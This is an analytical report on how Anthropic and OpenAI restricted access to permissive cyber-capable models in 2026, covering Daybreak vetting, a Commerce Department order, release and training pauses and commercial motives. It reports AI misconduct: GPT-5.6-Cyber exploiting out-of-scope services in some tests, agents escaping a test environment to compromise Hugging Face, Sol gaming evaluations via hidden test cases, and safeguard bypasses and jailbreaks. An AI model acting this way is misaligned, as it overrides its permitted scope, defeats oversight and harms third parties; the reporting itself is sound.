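By late November 2026 OpenAI had published detailed rules for Daybreak. Individuals who want Blue access must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan, and OpenAI does not offer the programme in every region. Organisations fill in a form and can be approved for Blue, Red or both. A large contract does not guarantee approval.

OpenAI then requires individual applicants to verify their identity. For organisations, it uses Persona to run a "Know Your Business" check, meant to establish that a company is genuine, and then assesses whether the organisation is suitable. These checks can catch invented people and sham companies, and they make it harder for someone OpenAI has banned to return under another name. They cannot reveal the intentions of a real person with a clean record or identify a dishonest employee at a respectable firm.

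Identity checks also exclude some honest users. OpenAI admits that it removed some Blue users' access because of a fault in its verification process. It asked them to apply again but did not promise to readmit them. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user describes losing access this way after more than a month and then failing the new check. Support staff could not restore the earlier result or change the new one. One complaint does not show how common such errors are, but a defender in this position has no obvious way to appeal.

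The next check protects accounts that OpenAI has already approved. Individual users must have a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves the account holder is present at sign-in, so a stolen password alone does not give access to the less restricted models. A key stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count. The device does not prevent misuse by the account's rightful owner, or by malicious software on a computer where the owner has already signed in.

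Users must also promise to work only on systems that they own or have permission to test. The promise does not screen out criminals by itself, since they can sign it too, but it sets out the limits for honest users and gives OpenAI clear grounds for closing an account. The model cannot check the promise. In OpenAI's example from May, the request for a live attack included only the target's address and no proof that the user was allowed to attack it.

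This leaves monitoring to catch misuse after approval. OpenAI can look for suspicious patterns in a user's requests, and it may block a request or send it to another model, even for Red users. But an authorised attack and a criminal one can look alike in the traffic, particularly if the criminal claims to be running a test. OpenAI also needs to see the traffic to monitor it. In April the company warned that it might limit permissive models for customers who do not let it retain their data, and that it has less insight into customers who reach its models through another company's platform. It nevertheless made GPT-5.6-Cyber available through one such platform almost at once. AWS's *Daybreak Red* gives 12 August as the launch date on Amazon's cloud service, where access is again limited to eligible customers.

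Companies can also benefit from the models indirectly, through OpenAI's partners. Ordinary Daybreak users may not resell their access or build it into a product for others, but partners such as Accenture, Cisco and CrowdStrike may use the models in security products and services. OpenAI lets partners either put approved abilities into a product with a fixed purpose or have their own trained staff operate the model and give customers the results. In both cases, customers cannot ask the model for whatever they like. However, OpenAI has to rely on the partner to make sure that a customer owns the systems it wants tested.

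These checks on users don't prevent the model itself from acting outside its permitted scope. OpenAI later found that GPT-5.6-Cyber, when given no special instructions about scope, avoided exploiting services outside it in 94.49% of tests, ETV Bharat reports. It therefore exploited them in about one test in 18, so an honest tester with a hardware key could cause harm unintentionally. When OpenAI launched the model, it acknowledged that reduced safeguards increase the risk from misalignment as well as from misuse. It urged customers to run the model in isolated environments and to use an automatic reviewer that can stop destructive actions.

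### Why a High rating allowed release

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*, the same level as Sol. The company found that the extra training had improved some specialised skills but had not raised the model to Critical. OpenAI can release a model rated High if it judges the safeguards sufficient.

For Sol, those safeguards include the filters and refusals that GPT-5.6-Cyber largely lacks. OpenAI said in April that its existing safeguards were good enough for the broad release of then-current models, but that deliberately permissive models "require more restrictive deployments and appropriate controls". It therefore relies on vetting users to prevent much of the misuse that refusals prevent in the public model.

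OpenAI also believes access to its models helps defenders more than attackers. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argued that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and that this gave defenders a chance to repair their systems first. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6-Cyber, because OpenAI trained it specifically to be better at exploitation.

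The Next Web points out that the framework governs how capable a model is, not who may use it. This is broadly right, though the safeguards the framework requires can include restricting access. A more serious limitation is that a capability rating is a poor guide to how easily a user can get a model to help with an attack. Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber are both rated High, but Sol completed 1.5% of the requests in OpenAI's test and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

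OpenAI soon stopped requiring a rating below Critical for release. It released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating, then in November gave GPT-5.6-Cyber's successor the same rating and released that too.

### GPT-6 Cyber and a narrower gate

OpenAI announced the successor, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. In a test on the Linux kernel, it produced working exploits for 948 flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same testing system. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym. It was also much better at respecting limits, avoiding services outside its permitted scope in 99.93% of tests without special instructions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents this restraint as one of the model's main features. This time, OpenAI published a system card with the announcement.

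At first only selected Red customers could use GPT-6 Cyber. According to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers the day it released GPT-6 Cyber, and planned to give them all access to the new model within weeks. In late November OpenAI still required separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and organisations had to register the internet addresses from which they would use it. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027.

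OpenAI has released each new permissive version to a small group first and to more users later. Meanwhile, the lower tier, Blue, became less useful with the newest general models. In August, Blue users had Sol without its outer filters. By late November, Blue access still reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol kept their standard safeguards for everyone outside Red. OpenAI said it was working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users.

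The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The complaint is strongest for independent researchers, who cannot apply for Red. Attackers need no approval to use open-weight models, though these models may be less capable than the one those researchers cannot get.

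### Whether this counts as withholding

It is reasonable to doubt that OpenAI withheld anything. The public already had Sol, and OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber for specialists from the start. It did not cancel a public launch or withdraw a product customers were using. Companies sell many products, such as surgical equipment, only to qualified professionals, and people do not normally call this withholding. OpenAI also invited defenders to apply and described the programme as a way to give them more access.

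Judged by the five questions at the start of this report, the restriction nevertheless looks like withholding. OpenAI held back a finished version of a model from everyone it had not approved. It made the decision itself, although it had discussed its approach with federal and state security officials. Its stated reason was the danger of misuse and misalignment when a model has fewer safeguards. OpenAI said in May that it expected access to broaden as identity checks, limits on approved use and monitoring improved. It gave no date or measure of success, so outsiders cannot check this condition any better than the one Anthropic set for Mythos-class models.

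The comparison with surgical equipment also partly fails because Sol's customers already pay for a model with much of the same ability, which OpenAI deliberately stops them from using. GPT-5.6-Cyber is therefore a case of withholding a permissive version of a model rather than a whole model.

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the public could not use its strongest model even for programming and research that had little to do with cyberattacks. OpenAI's customers could use Sol for all such work and went without only the more permissive security help. Anthropic's restriction became similarly narrow in June, with the split into Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic mostly chose the roughly 50 organisations that first received Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI took applications for a programme that it said in November had thousands of participants across both tiers.

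The two kinds of withholding also present attackers with different obstacles. Outsiders could not try to jailbreak Mythos Preview because they had no access to it, but anyone could try to jailbreak Sol, which OpenAI said was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and kept searching after release. This search matters at least as much as vetting Daybreak users, because an attacker who defeated Sol's safeguards could get much of what GPT-5.6-Cyber offers without applying for access.

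## How withholding differs from a pause, a delay and a government order

In the summer of 2026, ordinary customers lost access to several frontier models or had to wait for them. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 Sol. In August OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its own test results and also stopped some training. These events differ in who made the decision, what else stopped, and what had to happen before the model became available, though to a customer they could all look like withholding.

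### Pauses, cancellations and compelled withdrawals

A release pause is an announced, temporary stop to a planned public release. The developer still intends to sell the model, and if it no longer does, it has cancelled the release. A training pause halts the training of a model, whether or not the public would ever have used it. In a compelled withdrawal, a government orders a developer to take a model away from people who already have it.

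| Decision | What stops | What continues | Who decides | What ends it | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | General availability of a finished model or version | Training, internal use and sales to approved customers | The developer | The developer's own judgement, unless it has named a date or a measurable condition | That the public has no access; approved users can also describe the model |
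| Release pause | A planned launch | Usually testing and internal use, often training | The developer, sometimes at a government's request | A launch or a cancellation | Whether the launch happens, and when |
| Cancelled release | The plan to launch | Possibly internal use, and reuse of the work in a later model | The developer | Nothing, unless the developer revives the plan | Very little, since the model may survive inside the company or under another name |
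| Training pause | Some or all training runs | Sales of existing models and other research | The developer | The developer restarts training | Almost nothing without access to the company's records or computers |
| Compelled withdrawal | Use by everyone the order covers | The developer's other models, and any use the order does not cover | A government | The government lifts the order, or a court overturns it | That the service has stopped, and the legal grounds if the order becomes public |

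The categories overlap, since a developer that pauses the release of a finished model is also withholding it during the pause. Calling it a pause means the developer has said it intends to release the model later, and outsiders can check whether it does. A cancellation is withholding without that intention. A training pause is separate, because a company can stop training one model while it sells another to the public, or withhold one model while it trains the next.

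### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

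The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government had not told it to cut off Americans, so in that narrow sense Anthropic chose the wider shutdown. The alternative was to disobey the order until it had built a nationality check.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify a number of software flaws. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic had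 an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, who could have disputed it.

The legal basis was weaker than the order's effect might suggest. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies two grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
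- The Export Administration Regulations let the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence for an export, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The letter covered foreign nationals from every country, including Canada, although the regulation concerns only particular users in particular countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not identify which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

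A more basic question is whether someone who prompts a model and reads its answer has received an export. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But that requires someone to release the technology, and a user of Fable never sees its weights or source code. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software on a cloud service was not an export. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress that would give the department power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

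The department could answer that users can copy a hosted model through distillation, by training a rival on its answers. Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds the distillation argument weak because of how the regulations treat ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations expressly exclude that version from the rule on releases to foreigners. In the past, then, the rule has not applied just because someone could recover the underlying technology with a lot of work.

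These doubts played no visible part in ending the order. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. On 26 June the government began to loosen the controls with a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the government cleared roughly 100 companies and federal agencies that day. It lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit, and Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July.

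By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic promised to give government evaluators early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* cites a reported letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to collaborate on future releases.

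This was a compelled withdrawal, and it went further than withholding normally does. Partners Anthropic had approved for Mythos 5 lost access along with the public, and some of the company's own staff could not lawfully use the model. For a few days after 26 June, the government decided which outside organisations had access. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute, but that this order did not meet that standard.

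### GPT-5.6 Sol and the force of a request

The government dealt with OpenAI more gently. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

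OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview of Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, to about 20 organisations, whose names it did not publish. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* reports that these partners could use the models only through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined the models, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had made "many changes" after its exchanges with the administration.

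No law required OpenAI's delay. An executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to a highly capable model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and could choose those partners together with the government. The agencies had 60 days to design the framework, so it was not yet due when OpenAI began its preview. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance clearance of new models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's delay was based on voluntary agreements with the government's testing body.

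When a source told Axios in July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official objected. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

In practice OpenAI had less freedom than this implies. The request came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's best models off the market with a single letter. Lutnick, who had signed that letter, spoke to Altman about GPT-5.6 two days before the preview and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, describes the June executive order as voluntary in form but notes that it sets up a substantial system for reviewing models before release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser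 on AI, was blunter in a post that techyes quotes: "you do need an explicit green light from the government now".

OpenAI's explanation supports Ball's account more than the White House's. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the limited preview as the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks. If OpenAI had felt free to release the model broadly, it could have done so immediately. The explanation makes sense only if OpenAI expected a refusal to delay broad release longer than the preview would.

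Fear of an order like the one against Anthropic cannot fully explain OpenAI's relationship with the administration, because the two had begun discussing the release before that order. In the same post, OpenAI also justifies a phased release on the grounds that tests cannot capture every way people might misuse such a capable model, so it might have released Sol in stages anyway. But it probably would not have chosen a preview this narrow, since it told the government that this was not its preferred way to release models and warned publicly that such a process keeps good tools from defenders.

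The Sol preview is best classed as a release pause at a government's request. The decision was legally OpenAI's, but the evidence suggests that the company would have decided differently without the request. The preview therefore reveals little about whether OpenAI restrains itself, unlike the company's later decision to restrict GPT-5.6-Cyber. It does show that a request can stop a launch almost as effectively as an order if the company has recently seen a government issue one.

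### How OpenAI held GPT-6 Astra

In August OpenAI chose to delay the release of its model Astra. By its own account, OpenAI concluded internally on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, in line with its *Preparedness Framework*.

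Three days later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted users. For the rest of August, it sold them this less capable but more permissive model while keeping Astra from customers until it had better safeguards.

The pause ended after 27 days, when OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Only a small group of testers kept access to the strongest security functions, so from then on OpenAI was withholding a capability rather than delaying a model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's preparations included isolating its testing environments more thoroughly, so that models could not escape and break into other companies' systems. Restricting the list of customers would not have reduced that danger.

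The Astra case is closer to a checkable commitment than the Mythos case. OpenAI had published the threshold beforehand, named it when the model approached it, and described the safeguards before release. Since OpenAI judged the results itself, an outsider could check that it had followed these steps but not that its judgment was right.

### The training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's training pauses dealt with dangers that arise inside the company. In July, during an internal test of cyber capabilities, a large group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez puts the group at about 1,200 agents, 700 of which attacked. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four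 days later.

On 18 August, OpenAI cited this incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. Gonzales (2026) reports in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* that the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement.

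Both stops were short, and OpenAI kept selling its existing models during both. It restarted the large run on 28 August, less than a week before it released Astra.

OpenAI paused training again in September. It announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were in use by late November, so the pause did not keep new models from reaching customers for long. These launches do not show when training resumed, since a company can release a model it finished training before a pause. A training pause is therefore difficult to use as a public commitment, because customers learn that training has stopped or restarted only if the developer tells them, whereas they notice the end of a release pause the same day.

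In September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. It is hard to say whether this was a pause or a cancellation. OpenAI has said the model needed more time to meet safety standards, which sounds like a pause, but by late November the company had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. The new version number alone does not show whether OpenAI repaired GPT-6.1 Astra, trained a new model, or did something in between.

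Why a developer shelves a model matters more than what the decision is called. Vetting customers helps prevent misuse, but it does little about a model that may ignore its instructions. In that case, the developer has to fix the model, confine it much more tightly, or stop using it.

A developer that pauses training also falls behind any rival that continues, while one that withholds a model gives up some sales but can keep improving its technology at full speed. The industry's calls in September to slow down, and the pledge to pause that Anthropic had dropped from its policy in February, both concern limits on training.

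### What goes on while a model is withheld

Withholding limits which customers can use a model but doesn't affect most of the developer's other work. Between April and November, Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with three more generations of restricted Mythos models and sold access to approved partners.

Internal use also continues, and may matter most in the long run. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that developers use for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data and maintaining the company's own computer systems. Its definition includes models that some outside customers can also use, so it fits Mythos. The paper cites Anthropic's report that staff using Mythos Preview became about four times as productive on average. Even if the true figure is much lower, a developer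 can use a withheld model to build the next one faster.

Using a model internally carries risks even if it is never launched publicly. A misaligned model with access to a company's research could insert flaws into its code or corrupt the data used to train its successor. Thieves could steal the weights, and insiders could misuse the model without anyone outside the company knowing. In the July incident, when a model escaped from OpenAI's test, both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were involved in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Fortune. OpenAI has never publicly named the unreleased model and has since deactivated it.

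### Does withholding widen the gap in knowledge?

Critics of internal deployment argue that it leaves the public and lawmakers unable to judge the most capable systems. When a model is on general sale, thousands of researchers and customers can test it, report its failures and check the developer's claims against their own experience. If the developer keeps it inside the company or gives it to a few partners, most of that scrutiny disappears, but the model still influences later ones. Outsiders can then fall further behind in understanding these systems, because each generation helps to build the next before they have examined it properly.

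The law only partly fills this gap. Charnock and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and submit quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a model has been used. Neither specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose.

Developers can reply that they publish a good deal voluntarily. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos Preview published detailed test results for a model the public could not buy, and described embarrassing incidents inside the company. Outside testers sometimes see more than customers do. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers received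 unpublished versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers and found jailbreaks that helped the companies strengthen those classifiers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested Sol without its safeguards and recorded its highest scores yet on several expert-level biology tests.

Outside testing can leave a model's capabilities unclear even when the tester has good access. METR tried to estimate how long a task Sol could complete by itself, but the model often took shortcuts, such as finding hidden test cases instead of solving the problem. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted these shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

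The reply is convincing for models that a developer has announced and opened to testers, because a withheld model with a long system card can be better understood than a public one with a short card. It is much less convincing for the period before an announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI each chose what to disclose and when. Anthropic's employees had been using Mythos Preview widely for six weeks when the system card appeared, and the public learned of OpenAI's unnamed model only because of its part in an attack on another company.

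Charnock and colleagues propose that developers regularly disclose how their internal models differ from public ones, how long those models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. These disclosures could reveal business secrets and make competition worse, since a rival that learns of a large shift of computing power towards internal research may copy it. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted auditors in confidence. They also suggest that developers report test results after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, so that regulators would not have to wait for a launch that may never happen.

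## The reasons the developers gave and the commercial explanations

Anthropic and OpenAI both said they restricted their models to prevent cyberattacks. But restricting a model can also save computing power, attract attention, make the model harder for rivals to copy, please a government or win large customers. Each explanation predicts something about when a company will widen access and on what terms, so outsiders can check them against prices and later releases.

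### What the developers said

In April Anthropic argued that broad access to Claude Mythos Preview could speed up attacks, that safeguards to prevent this were not ready, and that defenders needed time to repair their software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that they expect AI models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as fuzzers did. Fuzzers are older tools that look for bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs. Until then, attackers could gain the advantage if developers release models carelessly. The model also reduced the skill an attacker would need. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

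Anthropic worried more about Claude Mythos's ability to build exploits than its ability to find flaws. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model's skill at building exploits "one of our primary motivations" for the restricted release. They were most concerned that it could combine partial exploits into a complete attack.

OpenAI also said it wanted to give defenders time by equipping them before attackers used AI at scale. Mythos Preview's security skill came with general improvements in programming rather than from specific security training, so until Anthropic had suitable filters, it could restrict that skill only by restricting the whole model. OpenAI, by contrast, had to restrict only a permissive version of its model, and its condition for wider access was better checks on users.

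The release of Claude Fable 5 in June fits better with the explanation that Anthropic was waiting for safeguards such as filters than with the explanation that it was giving defenders time to repair enough software. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, said in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the company was releasing the model because it felt more confident in its guardrails. A week earlier, Anthropic had described checking and patching flaws as the bottleneck in cybersecurity, but it named only better safeguards as a requirement for general release. This evidence is weak because Anthropic itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

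OpenAI's record is mixed. It opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to more organisations in November, as it had said it would. By then, however, it had stopped taking applications from individuals for that tier, although better identity checks should have made individuals easier to admit.

### Scarce computing power and high running costs

Large models are expensive to run, and a developer with too few chips cannot serve everyone. *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the high price of Mythos Preview, five times that of Anthropic's Opus 4, may simply have reflected the cost of running it on the hardware then available. The post predicted that the cost would fall to about twice that of Opus 4 by the end of 2026, as Anthropic and its cloud partners installed newer chips. This analysis is about price, but it suggests a commercial reason for withholding the model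 from the public until then.

If this explanation is right, Anthropic should have widened access when the model became cheaper to run, which is roughly what happened in June. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 was much cheaper than Mythos Preview and was priced at twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8. Prices had therefore reached the expected ratio about six months early. Price is only a rough guide to running costs, since a company can also lower prices by accepting a smaller profit. Anthropic did not mention new computing capacity as a condition for general release in its April or 2 June announcements. Still, the timing of the June release is as consistent with cheaper computing as with better filters.

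Running costs can't explain the restrictions on later releases. By November, Anthropic was charging $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos 5.2, about a third of the April prices, but still sold it only to vetted organisations. It sold Fable 5.2, the same underlying model, to the public at the same price. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber even though it had built it on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on general sale. OpenAI notes that the Cyber version tends to use more tokens, but it could cover the extra cost by charging for them.

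A shortage of chips doesn't fully explain the April terms either. A company in that position can raise its prices or limit each customer's usage. It has less reason to forbid customers with access from using the model for ordinary programming, as Anthropic did. Limited capacity may have made it easier for Anthropic to give up two months of public sales, but it doesn't explain the restrictions that remained.

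### Publicity

Critics had called OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 a publicity stunt, and several people, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, said much the same about Mythos Preview. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him comparing Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", but only to chosen customers. Anthropic competes directly with OpenAI, and Altman conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in credits, not charging them that amount.

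Some people with less to gain were also sceptical. In The Tech Report's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier says many smaller models are just as capable. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, was offered access through Project Glasswing. ProPakistani's *New Test Shows Anthropic’s Claude Mythos is the “Greatest Marketing Stunt Ever”* reports that a scan of curl's code with the model produced only one confirmed flaw, of low severity, and that Stenberg called the launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

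Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, was harsher. NewsX's *Mythos drama* quotes his post of 9 April: "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion." Accusing Anthropic of self-delusion is different from accusing it of marketing, because a company that has deluded itself believes its own warnings and may restrict its model sincerely. In June LeCun also attacked the US government's order against Anthropic's models, which he compared to banning the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). The two remarks are consistent, because if the danger is imaginary, restricting access blocks the spread of knowledge without improving safety.

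Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, has accused Anthropic of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety". She was commenting on the company's changes to its safety policy, not on Mythos, in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She argues that Anthropic has concentrated on possible future catastrophes and neglected the harm its products can do now. People had already used Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data. Her criticism about present harm also applies to the withholding of Mythos Preview, which did nothing about misuse of the models already on sale.

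A desire for publicity explains Anthropic's dramatic announcement better than it explains the restrictions that remained. If Anthropic mainly wanted publicity, it should have dropped the restrictions once they had attracted attention, especially where they annoyed paying customers. It did put most of the model's abilities on sale after two months of publicity, but in November it was still blocking some cybersecurity and biology requests, which frustrated customers and was unlikely to make many headlines.

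A restriction can be good publicity and still be justified. The software developer Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to "build buzz". But in his own post on the launch, he found the security risks credible and called giving trusted teams extra time "a reasonable trade-off".

### What outsiders can verify

The publicity explanation is stronger if Anthropic exaggerated what the model could do. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends reading the documents released with a new model as advertising aimed at customers and investors. The advice is sensible, but readers can check some of the claims in these documents.

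Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence. The research group combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had found little difference between the two models, but Epoch AI points out that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one partners received in April. Others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

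Epoch AI is less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of recorded flaws rated high or critical was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Part of this increase may have come from spending more on the search, since Anthropic had promised partners so much free use. AISLE, a security start-up, also claims that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding an unknown one in a large program, but this suggests that older tools could have found some of the publicised flaws. Stenberg's result also suggests that older tools could find such flaws, since programmers had already checked curl with several AI tools, which may have left little for Mythos Preview to find.

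Outsiders can therefore best check exploit-building, the skill that worried Anthropic most, because they can test it on known flaws without details of new ones. Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities was much harder to check. As of 7 April, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, complains that the 244-page system card contains no count of zero-days, no list of their public identifiers and no false-positive rate.

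Carlini and colleagues report elsewhere that human contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. On this basis, they estimate that the remaining findings include more than a thousand critical flaws. However, the contractors worked for Anthropic, which sends them the flaws it considers most severe, so the sample may not represent the rest.

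Anthropic promised to reveal the documents behind its published hashes within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the software's maker. Readers can then confirm individual finds, but the hashes don't establish the total. Outsiders also can't easily enforce the deadline, because they don't know when Anthropic reported each flaw. Similarly, with GPT-5.6-Cyber, anyone can look up the Chrome flaw by its public identifier, CVE-2026-15903, but not the hundreds of flaws OpenAI reported in unnamed products.

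### Protection against copying

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that are "distilled and commoditized" after release, mainly by Chinese developers. A company can delay the copying by selling only to customers it trusts. Thompson finds Anthropic's actions understandable but thinks the way the company justifies them provokes cynics.

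Anthropic clearly worries about copying, since Fable 5's classifiers also block attempts at distillation. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 also gives deliberately worse answers to questions about building the most advanced AI. That limit suits a company protecting its lead, but it could also slow the spread of dangerous models. Blocking distillation also has a safety purpose, because a copy might not have the original's safeguards.

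Even so, fear of copying does not explain the pattern of access well. Rivals would probably most want to copy Mythos's general abilities in programming and research, which Anthropic began selling to the public in June. It withheld help with cyberattacks, which is worth less to most rivals. It also gave Google, a rival, early access. Fear of copying explains the restrictions on GPT-5.6-Cyber even less well, because anyone could already try to distil Sol, and the restricted version mainly added a greater willingness to answer.

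### Good standing with governments and sales to large customers

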